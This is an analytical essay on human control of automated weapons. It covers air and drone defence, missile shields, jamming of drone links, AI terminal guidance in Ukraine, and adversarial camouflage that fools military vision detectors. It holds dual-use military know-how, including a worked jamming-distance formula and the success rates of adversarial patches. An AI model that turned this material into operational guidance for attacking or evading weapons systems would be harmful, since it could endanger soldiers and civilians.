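| Arrangement | What people decide | Drones the base can fire at | The helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | About 60 tracks, 10 seconds each | About 60 | Safe unless a supervisor approves it by mistake |
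| Approval of the wave | Whether the attack is real | 100 | At risk unless somebody removes it from the list |
| Limits with a veto | The limits beforehand, then the odd tracks | 95 or more | Safe if it falls outside the limits |

It makes sense for a person to approve the wave as a whole when the only doubt is whether an attack is under way. An officer could spend 30 seconds deciding that and leave the weapons 170 seconds to work. But that one judgement covers 101 objects, and it may be wrong about one of them.

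With the third arrangement, the commander might allow automatic fire only at small objects approaching the base below 500 metres at 40 to 60 metres a second. Suppose 95 drones fit this description, while five drones and the helicopter don't. The supervisors then have two tracks each and can spend 100 seconds on each one instead of 10. They can also veto fire at the other 95, but they don't have time to look at them all. If the helicopter happens to fly at 55 metres a second and fits the other limits, it may be fired on before anyone has looked at it.

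The defence may also be limited by its weapons rather than by approval. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, point out that a laser can engage only one target at a time and must hold its beam there for seconds. If it needs five seconds per drone, one laser can destroy 40 in the 200 seconds, fewer than the three supervisors can approve. Automating the approvals would then save no more buildings until the base had more lasers.

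Each approval may take longer than ten seconds when the sky is crowded. The combat centre of an American warship holds 10 to 20 sailors, and a retired captain told Ziezulewicz that they typically listen to one circuit in each ear. When a drone and a friendly jet fly on the same bearing at similar ranges, the radar or the crew can swap their labels, and somebody has to check them again. A former destroyer captain said this is hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Crews also see false tracks that seem to approach the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. An automatic system might fire at these tracks, and sailors who have dismissed them all day might also dismiss a real missile.

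Three supervisors do not always give three independent opinions. The same captain described how one ship can impose a label on a track throughout the shared data network, even if another ship disagrees.

### How existing defences divide the work

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces automatic air defence to an American gun fire-control system of the Second World War and reports that at least 89 countries have some form of it. The operating principle has barely changed. A radar detects an object, and a computer judges the threat mainly by the object's path and speed. Most systems can run with the operator either in the loop, approving each attack, or on the loop, supervising and able to intervene.

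Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the U.S. Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, can search for targets, track them, fire and check the result by itself. Guns of this type exist for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann, *Close-in Weapons Systems*, 2025). According to SIPRI, before Phalanx fires, the object must be getting closer, its predicted path must hit the ship, and its speed must be within limits the crew can adjust. None of these tests establishes that the object is a missile. Guns of this type rarely carry equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, so the crew's main protection against a mistake is deciding when to switch the gun on.

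Other systems have more time and use people differently:

| System | What it protects | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | One ship | Probably on the loop as standard |
| Aegis | A ship or a fleet | Fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Patriot | A wide area | In or on the loop, depending on the threat |
| Iron Dome | A city or border area | In or on the loop, depending on the threat |
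| Trophy and similar systems | One armoured vehicle | No part in each shot, though the crew can switch it off |
| Super aEgis II | The edge of a base | In the loop for all users in 2017 |

Aegis can attack as well as defend, which helps explain why the navy tightly restricts its automatic mode. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and calculates whether it is worth intercepting. Its task is easier than Patriot's in one respect, because an unguided rocket's arc is unlike the flight path of any airliner.

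Systems that protect vehicles from anti-tank weapons must react too quickly for a person to approve each shot. SIPRI found 17 models that destroy incoming weapons, all designed to act on their own once activated. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that takes half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. The crew still decides whether to turn the system on, which is a serious decision because many of these systems fire explosives that can kill nearby soldiers or civilians. On uncrewed vehicles, Israel's Trophy system reportedly shuts down if the remote operator loses contact, so its designers preferred losing the vehicle to leaving the weapon unsupervised.

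The South Korean company DODAAM designed Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, to fire at people without approval. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, and by 2017 every user had set the gun to require a password and a manual command. It can detect a person 2.2 kilometres away at night, a distance that takes nearly 25 minutes to walk, so the buyers gave up very little by keeping a person in control.

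Defences against small drones are still changing quickly, and they depend on people more than advertised. Lange (2026), a commentator on military technology, writes that drones built to ram other drones often miss at demonstrations because their software "fools itself" or glitches, and that Ukraine relies on thousands of human pilots and crews to fly its interceptors. This is only one person's account, but it illustrates why removing the operator makes a defence faster only if the machine can do the operator's job.

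Defenders sometimes fail to act for reasons other than a lack of time. In December 2023, drones flew over the American base at Langley, Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. As Gopalaswamy and Dant recount, the base detected them but couldn't tell what they were for, and nobody there had legal authority to act. A month later, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning, and killed three soldiers. Nobody fired an interceptor. A faster machine would have helped at Tower 22 only if it could tell the two drones apart, and it wouldn't have removed the legal obstacle at Langley.

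The Pentagon has since tried to remove delays of that kind. In a memo of November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo should help a base like Langley, which had plenty of time but lacked the authority to act. It could also weaken the authority to refuse, because an official who expects to be faulted for every refusal but not for a needless shot has a reason to approve. On a tense border, the object may be a neighbour's aircraft that has strayed.

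### Missiles just after launch

The hardest case is a long-range ballistic missile whose engines are still burning. This "boost phase" typically lasts three to five minutes, according to IDGA, which organises defence conferences. Defenders want to hit the missile then because one hit destroys everything on board. Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward* argues that a single interceptor can do what would later take a barrage, because a missile that has finished boosting may release several warheads along with decoys. The company hopes to sell such interceptors, but physicists who are more doubtful about them accept the point about decoys. A talk to the American Physical Society, *The "Golden Dome"*, adds that interceptors based on land, at sea or on aircraft can't reach the missile in time from a safe distance, which leaves space as the only place to base them.

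Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any given moment nearly all of them are too far from a missile launch to intercept it. Breaking Defense (2026) calls this the "absentee ratio". In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on costs, modelled a layer of satellites that could fire two interceptors at each of ten almost simultaneous launches. IDGA reports that the layer needed 7,800 satellites to fire those 20 interceptors.

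A rough calculation shows how a human decision makes this problem worse. Suppose a missile burns for 240 seconds and the sensors need 60 to detect it and establish its course, which leaves 180 seconds for the interceptor to fly. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor has only 150 and can cover five-sixths of the distance. The area each satellite can guard is proportional to the square of that distance, so the defender needs (180/150)² = 1.44 times as many satellites. If the CBO's figure of 7,800 satellites includes no time for a human decision, adding 30 seconds would raise it to about 11,200. The calculation ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, among other factors. It suggests that human approval in the boost phase is possible but very expensive, at least against a missile that burns for four minutes. If the missile burns for only three minutes, a 30-second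 decision leaves the interceptor 90 seconds to fly.

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, now called Golden Dome, to defend against every kind of missile attack from any adversary. In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, set a narrower priority. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes it as defence against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. The Pentagon plans to connect existing defences by 2028 and add newer technology by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does everything in the original order.

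Golden Dome may never include interceptors in orbit. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in August 2026, the first of four milestones, and flight tests begin in 2027. But the Pentagon will not decide on production until industry has shown that they work, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026). Guetlein now says he won't build them unless they are "affordable and scalable", as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports. Without them, Golden Dome would depend on interceptors that meet a missile later in its flight, when people have more time to decide.

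Views differ on whether people could have a part in the orbital layer. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the command system must decide without human input because the timelines are too short (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Guetlein prefers a sliding scale, in which the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and becomes more automatic as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, object that this leaves open who changes the level of automation, on what evidence, and what happens once an enemy learns how to change it.

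Guetlein's scale is also hard to reconcile with his priority. A surprise attack on the leadership comes when the country thinks it is at peace, so the slider would be at its slowest setting during the attack the system is meant to stop. Leaving it on automatic all the time would solve that problem but risk destroying a harmless rocket. Shortly after launch, a missile is usually over the territory of the state that fired it, and its destination may not yet be clear. It could be a test or a rocket carrying a satellite. If an automatic interceptor destroyed it, the United States would have attacked another country's property over that country's soil without anyone in Washington intending to.

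Rules written beforehand could reduce this danger. The system might hold fire on any single launch from a known space centre, or on any launch that a government had announced, and fire without human approval only when dozens of missiles rise together from known bases. Such rules would work best against a huge attack, which is hard to mistake for a test. But Scientific American reports that even a system of thousands of interceptors would not be built to stop a large Russian or Chinese strike. The attack Golden Dome is supposed to handle may consist of one or two missiles, which are the easiest to confuse with something harmless.

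Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's civil defence service as a model. A radar detection can set off public warnings within seconds and without human approval, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them on thousands of real launches. The comparison is useful for method, but it understates the harm an error could do, because a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Defenders against intercontinental attack also will not have thousands of real launches to rehearse with.

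### Why people have accepted automatic defence

Even campaigners against autonomous weapons have raised few objections to the older defensive systems. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) acknowledges that ship guns such as Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, most of these older systems are defensive, stay in one place with their operator beside them, and attack a narrow, fixed class of target.

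Some governments tried to protect defensive weapons from regulation by calling them "automatic" instead of "autonomous". Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, rejects the distinction because engineers use the two words interchangeably. For Sauer, the target matters instead. A frigate that can fire only at incoming missiles, and runs in autonomous mode briefly on an empty sea, is still under human control "in design and use", but a tank gun in a city would need a person to trigger every shell.

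The same features make these defences fairly safe for stability. When Phalanx destroys a missile, nobody on the other side dies and the attacker loses only a missile it had already fired. In the model of escalating replies, the interception gives the enemy nothing new to answer. It can also give leaders time, since a captain whose ship has survived doesn't have to decide whether to retaliate while dealing with casualties. Because the gun reaches only a few kilometres, it can't easily surprise a neighbour who stays farther away.

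Each of these reasons has limits. An aircraft is an object too, and it may have people in it. Such defences can shoot down friendly jets, as in the Patriot deaths of 2003 and the loss of an American fighter to a US warship over the Red Sea in 2024. If a defence shot down a rival's aircraft by mistake, the rival could see it as the first shot of a war. A longer range makes this mistake more likely because the defended area covers more of other countries' airspace. SIPRI notes that crews usually load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the computer during an operation. The flight path of a rival's patrol jet will not be included unless the two governments exchange such information.

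Sauer also points out that outsiders cannot tell how much a weapon depends on human input. The neighbouring state may see the border battery's launchers but not whether they are set to fire automatically, and in a crisis it will probably assume they are. This is one reason for a defender to tell its rival where automatic fire applies. If the defender publishes a 15-kilometre zone around the base, pilots can avoid it, but an attacker also learns where the battery will not fire automatically.

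A defence that works perfectly can still make attacking more tempting for the side that has it, and a human supervisor can't correct this because the system has made no mistake. Israel's army reported far fewer armoured vehicles lost in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks carried the Trophy defence system, than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in other ways, but commanders can more easily send a tank forward when it is harder to destroy.

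Even a small national shield may have the same effect. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear missiles and the shield can stop ten. If the rival fires all 300, the shield stops only about 3 per cent of them and hardly matters. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 285, the shield can stop ten of the 15 that remain. A defence that its owner sincerely describes as protection against a rogue state may therefore look to a larger power like part of a plan for a first strike, whether a person or a machine controls the launch.

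The part of Golden Dome that protects leaders could have the opposite effect and give a government more time to decide whether to launch. A government that expects to survive a sudden strike has less reason to launch on warning or to delegate launch authority in advance, and a few defences around the capital might provide that protection. Rivals would be more likely to believe that the defences were meant for this purpose if the interceptors could not also protect the missile fields and cities of a country preparing to attack.

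## Does a link to a human operator make a weapon easier to stop?

A sailor in charge of a ship's gun sits close to it, and the order to fire travels along a wire. The pilot of an attack drone may be 20 kilometres away and usually has to send every command by radio. An enemy who breaks the radio link can defeat the drone without hitting it. This vulnerability is the strongest military argument against continuous human control, because it remains even when the pilot has good information, enough time and full authority.

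The connection also lets the pilot call off an attack if a supposed tank turns out to be a tractor or if a ceasefire begins, so both the owner and the enemy can use it to stop the drone. The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence on whether an army can keep this ability for itself while denying it to the enemy. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports an estimate by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, that drones carry out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. Fedorov was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time, but even a much lower share would make the control link one of the most important targets in the war.

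### What jamming does to a drone

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another carries the video back. The pilot needs both, because without the video they can't see where the drone is going, and without the command signal they can't steer it to its target, even if the other signal still works.

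A jammer transmits noise that drowns out a signal at the receiver. The receiver for commands is on the drone, so a jammer beside the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. Let *D* be the distance from the pilot to the target, and let *k* be the jammer's power on the drone's frequency divided by the pilot's power. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the link fails once the noise at the drone is as strong as the commands, it fails at a distance from the target of

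*x* = *D*√*k* / (1 + √*k*)

Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target, and the jammer has to spread its power over so many frequencies that *k* is only 0.01. The link then fails about 900 metres from the target, a distance the drone covers in 36 seconds at 25 metres a second. A jammer four times as powerful would break the link at 1.7 kilometres.

The video receiver is beside the pilot, so a jammer disrupts it best from nearby. If the drone is ten kilometres from the pilot and the jammer is five, distance alone gives the jammer's signal a fourfold advantage in strength at the receiver. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), this made it hard to stay in contact with drones after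 launch. The placement matters because a drone that loses contact near the front line may not yet have found a target.

According to a Euromaidan Press summary of *Forbes* reporting from around the end of 2024, jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached a target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when a drone dives, even without jamming.

Longer-range drones usually also depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or fake. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports a Ukrainian ministry's description of one remedy, in which software compares the drone's camera view of roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite pictures loaded before launch. This replaces the satellite signal, but people still decide what to attack.

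### Why the crew becomes a target

A remote pilot is safer than one in a cockpit, but the pilot's transmitter reveals its own position. Two receivers some distance apart can each measure the direction of the signal, and the transmitter lies where the two lines cross. If a bearing is wrong by half a degree, the line misses by about 90 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres. That is close enough for a reconnaissance drone to start searching, and both armies in Ukraine hunt each other's drone crews. Killing a crew ruins the current flight, as jamming does, and also prevents all the crew's later flights.

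Crews can protect themselves by moving often, transmitting briefly, or running a cable to an antenna placed some way from their shelter. Better software makes the loss of a pilot less damaging, because a replacement needs less training. Soldiers can now learn to operate drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, although half an hour is too short to learn to distinguish military targets from civilian buildings.

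The location of the crew can also affect whether a war spreads. If pilots work from a neighbouring country, or their signals pass through a foreign company's satellites, the enemy has a reason to attack people or equipment outside the war zone. A drone that needs no link after launch removes that reason.

### Cables, relays and software

Armies have found several ways to keep drones useful under jamming, and most of these methods keep a person involved until late in the attack.

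| Method | Last point at which a person can decide | What can still defeat it, apart from shooting it down |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio control | Impact, if the link holds | Jamming, terrain, loss of the crew |
| Fibre-optic cable | Impact | A broken cable, distance, loss of the crew |
| Radio relay | Impact, if the link holds | Jamming, loss of the relay or the crew |
| Terminal guidance | Lock-on, or later if the link holds | Loss of the link before lock-on, or a failed lock |
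| Full autonomy | Launch | A target that the software fails to recognise |

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it that carries both commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace, and the pilot can turn the drone away at the last second. But the drone has to carry the whole reel, the cable can snag or snap, and its length limits how far the drone can fly. The Institute for the Study of War points out that wire-guided weapons are decades old, but Russian fibre-optic drones still caused Ukraine serious problems from mid-2024.

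Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now linked to their pilots by cable, up from about a fifth. The Guard is a large force facing some of the heaviest jamming in the world, and it has mostly chosen a better link to a human pilot. This weakens the claim that jamming forces an army to choose between a useless drone and an autonomous one. However, this is only one force, and a cable suits short flights at the front better than attacks on supply depots 100 kilometres behind it.

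A relay extends a radio link by receiving the signal partway and sending it on. CSIS notes that Ukrainian crews can turn an ordinary FPV drone into a relay by adding equipment. A satellite can do the same over much greater distances. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia stepped up drone attacks on Ukrainian supply lines in late 2025 and January 2026, and that Russian forces have since looked for alternatives to the satellite network Starlink to achieve the same effect. Starlink belongs to an American company, and an army that controls its weapons through a foreign network can lose human control of them because of a decision made in another country.

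Terminal guidance needs the link only until the pilot picks a target on the screen. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports that the software then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. In the jamming example, where the link failed 900 metres out, software that could lock on from a kilometre would allow the attack to continue. Software with a range of 500 metres would leave 400 metres in which neither the pilot nor the software was steering towards a target.

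Estimates of the lock-on range vary widely. CSIS says that the range of target recognition has increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for nearly two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that a Ukrainian module called TFL-1 guides FPV drones over the last 400 to 500 metres.

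### How much terminal guidance improves a drone's chances

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, which is 6.7 drones at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. This is close to CSIS's own figures of eight or nine drones per target without autonomous navigation and one or two with it.

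Averages understate the benefit to a commander who must be fairly sure of a hit. For at least a 95 per cent chance, the commander needs 19 drones at the lower success rate but only three at the higher. The crew also spends less time exposed. If each flight requires 15 minutes of transmission, a hit takes 100 minutes on average at the lower rate and 20 at the higher.

The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. It also uses a loose standard of success, since Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. A hit that lands a few metres off may be good enough against a parked lorry but may do little to a tank if it misses the weak spot.

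Resistance to jamming probably does not explain the whole rise in the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent. If jamming brings down half of all drones and 15 per cent of the total succeed, then defeating the jammers completely would raise the rate only to 30 per cent. Jamming would have to stop four drones out of five to account for the full rise. Otherwise, some of the improvement must come from software that steers more steadily than a tired or frightened pilot, or from differences in the targets and crews.

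Commanders have been less enthusiastic than developers. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of the *Forbes* report, developers claimed a hit rate of 80 per cent. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, who uses the name Michael, called his unit's few tests "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, and summer foliage made this harder. Michael thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80 per cent, but he expected the software to help against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

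Both accounts can be right. An army has a limited number of skilled pilots with good equipment, so software that makes an average pilot perform like an expert is valuable even if it doesn't help experts. The same software may also work on roads but fail in a wood a few hundred metres away.

The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI-guided drones at scale. Footage from early 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. The Ukrainian manufacturer with nearly two years of testing experience called the technology "raw" and said that it struggled with moving targets, though it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. If a lock fails after the link is lost, the drone may hit something else even if the pilot chose the right target.

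Later reports are more favourable but rely on few cases. RBC-Ukraine says that the first ten test launches with the TFL-1 module all hit their targets. A drone with a true success rate of 75 per cent would hit ten out of ten about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that the module is much better than CSIS estimated. The Gaze, citing Reuters, quotes a pilot who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. The pilot said the drone would "absolutely" not have reached it without the extra guidance.

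### From a tiny share to routine use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones its industry built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study and once advised the Ukrainian government, told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher, because she had counted only drones that definitely used AI guidance. She estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

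It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that goal, but use has grown a great deal. A defence source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and an AI-enabled camera system that can detect, track and attack targets. Ukraine therefore used as many of this one AI-guided weapon in three months as it had ordered of all types in 2024.

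Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones, and says that this guidance has largely solved the problem of lost links. UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the software can stay locked on a target over the last several hundred metres under heavy jamming. The doubts of early 2025 therefore no longer reflect how widely armies use the technology, but they may still hold when the target is a soldier among trees or a vehicle that drives behind a house.

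People may still choose the targets as AI guidance becomes more common. CSIS found that Ukrainian operators kept the decision to attack and could override the software. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) says that AI still cannot fully replace the operator. The published description of the Hornet doesn't specify how often a person confirms its target, which may vary by mission.

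### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a Ukrainian businessman, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a test in which drones had apparently killed soldiers with no person choosing the targets. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones flew to the front line, cut their communications and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". Their software then searched a set area for targets and attacked them.

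Kokhanovskyy is chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, so the story advertises what his company can do. Small Wars Journal also reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. It has reason to stay silent, because its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

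Nobody watched the attacks through the drones' cameras. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) says that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that people concluded the autonomous drones had killed them. The conclusion is plausible, but soldiers were dying from many causes near Chasiv Yar that year, and an autonomous drone may leave no video or operator's log that could show how these soldiers died.

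Even if the account is accurate, it does not show that the drones worked well. If each death took one drone, two deaths from ten drones would be a success rate of 20 per cent, the top of CSIS's range for ordinary piloted drones. The rest may have hit equipment, missed, or found nothing to attack. InternetUA notes that nobody knows how the drones compared with human pilots, and that a weapon set to attack anything in an area could also hit friendly troops or civilians. That danger may explain why Ukraine reportedly ran the test only once.

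### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. According to a *New York Times* investigation, summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks was supposed to pick the exact target. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the station.

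Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that no pilot was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six of them flew as a group, and none was transmitting. Each contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted, and experts found terrain images for navigation on it, and code that showed what sorts of target the drone could recognise.

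Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia and benefits when Russian weapons look reckless. The *New York Times* reporters examined the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could steer this type of drone after launch. It is less certain what, if anything, the software on the fatal drone had selected.

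Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. People did choose the petrol station, however, and its propane tanks could arguably count as a "specific target group", which would make the drone only semi-autonomous under the American directive. But the operators could not see the building, notice the people there or call off the attack.

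*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues for a treaty and objects that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". It says that once a drone has lost contact, people can be judged only on what they did before launch. A working video link might have helped the three people in Zaporizhzhia, because a pilot could have flown round the building or turned away on seeing civilians. But a pilot under orders to blow up fuel tanks in a city might have completed the attack and killed more people.

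Russia and Ukraine are both still experimenting with autonomous weapons. In May 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described Russian drones that reportedly flew in groups of two to six and needed no approval for the final strike. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

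### When a choice made before the link fails is enough

Terminal guidance keeps most of the military benefit of autonomy if the link usually fails after the pilot has found a target, but much less if it usually fails earlier. Suppose an army launches 100 drones at vehicles, and 70 of them lose their links at some point on the way. Any drone that still has a pilot or suitable software to steer it to a target hits that target 80 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and the example generously assumes that software can find the right target as well as a person can.

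| Where the 70 drones lose contact | Hits with a pilot only | Hits with terminal guidance | Hits with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 before the pilot has found a target, 50 after | 24 | 64 | 80 |
| 60 before the pilot has found a target, 10 after | 24 | 32 | 80 |

In the first case, terminal guidance provides 40 of the 56 extra hits that full autonomy would bring, or about 71 per cent. In the second, it provides only eight, or 14 per cent. Fibre-optic cable would work well in both cases if the targets were close enough. Even if one cable in four broke, 75 drones would get through and score 60 hits.

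Jammers along the front line and targets far behind it both create the second case. A person can still choose a fixed target, such as a bridge or a fuel depot, by marking it on a map before launch. This is harder with a mobile missile launcher, which can move before the drone arrives. A drone without a link then has to search an area and identify what it finds without human help. Full autonomy offers the largest military gain in this kind of attack, but it also leaves the most room for a mistake.

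Like limits set in advance, a human choice of target can become outdated. A drone that locks on 500 metres from its target and flies at 25 metres a second acts on a decision made 20 seconds earlier. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour acts on one made 100 minutes earlier. A targeted fuel depot will still be there, but a refugee convoy may have stopped beside it, or the two governments may have agreed to a ceasefire. Ukraine's reported use of Hornets works out at about 110 a day. If each flew for 100 minutes, seven or eight would be in the air when a ceasefire began, and without a link nobody could recall them. The other side would see several attacks after the agreement and might conclude that it had been a trick.

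Jamming a drone that crosses a tense border, like shooting down a missile, kills nobody and so gives the other side little to avenge. When a drone has no link to break, the defender has to shoot it down or attack the people who launch it. Killing the crew on the other side of the border is much more serious than shooting down a drone, which is usually a small matter.

A designer can try to keep a drone recallable while preventing the enemy from jamming the recall signal. A coded stop command contains far less information than live video, so it can get through noise that would blank a pilot's screen. The drone could receive the command without transmitting anything that reveals its position. The crew would need a transmitter, but it need not be near their shelter.

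The designer still has to decide what the drone does if it receives no signal. If it continues, an enemy can't stop the attack by jamming, but heavy jamming may block a genuine recall. If it turns back, it attacks only with a person's continuing consent, but any sufficiently powerful jammer can defeat it. An army might reasonably have the drone continue when the software has already locked onto a tank, and turn back when it is on a long flight during ceasefire talks.

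## Are unsupervised systems easier to deceive or take over?

A drone with no radio link gives an enemy no link to jam, but it still depends on its camera, navigation and software. An enemy can try to change what the camera sees or how the software interprets it. If a person checks the result before an attack, the enemy has to deceive the person as well as the machine. How much this helps depends on what the person can see. If the officer at the border battery sees only the words "cruise missile", anyone who can fake that label can also deceive the officer, however alert the officer is.

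### Camouflage, printed patterns and decoys

Armies have long hidden vehicles under branches and nets, and software trained only on pictures of uncovered vehicles is bad at detecting vehicles hidden this way. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on real photographs of seven of the same types under camouflage. Its score, which measures how well it finds each vehicle, marks its position and names its type, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. When the researchers used an AI image editor to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score rose to 69.9. Even drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6.

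Most of these vehicles were close and easy to see, so a person would have known something was there. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A soldier might find that hard too, since six of the seven types have tracks, a turret and a gun, but the researchers did not test people. Confusing one type with another could be serious near a border, because the seven included the Russian T-90 as well as the American M1A2 and the German Leopard 2.

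An attacker can also compute a pattern that confuses a particular vision model. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute put camouflage on computer-generated people. A detector scored 0.70 out of 1 at finding them when the patches of colour were arranged at random, and 0.26 when a computer had optimised the arrangement. The optimised version looks much like ordinary military camouflage, so a human who saw the wearer would still recognise a soldier. But changing the colours removed most of the effect, and the researchers have not yet tried the pattern on real clothing.

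Such patterns often work less well when printed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) calculated a pattern for car roofs that cut an older detector's score from 56.2 to 6.0 in edited images. A random pattern cut it to 20.0, so about 72 per cent of the fall came from simply covering the roof. Woo and Lee then put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on real cars and filmed them from heights of 40 and 60 metres. The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal.

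Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, had less success with decals on two die-cast model vehicles. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs, which were taken from heights equivalent to about 20 to 50 metres. With so few photographs, the decals' true success rate could be as high as 13 per cent. The decals had also barely affected detectors in simulation, so this was not a hard test for the detector.

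In simulation, the decals did much better against a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing a box around each object. With the camera almost directly overhead, they defeated this model in 69 per cent of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Their success rate also fell to 4 per cent when the camera was tilted 40 to 50 degrees from the vertical. A reconnaissance drone that flies higher, or an attack drone that dives at a slant, would seldom view the decals in the conditions where they work best.

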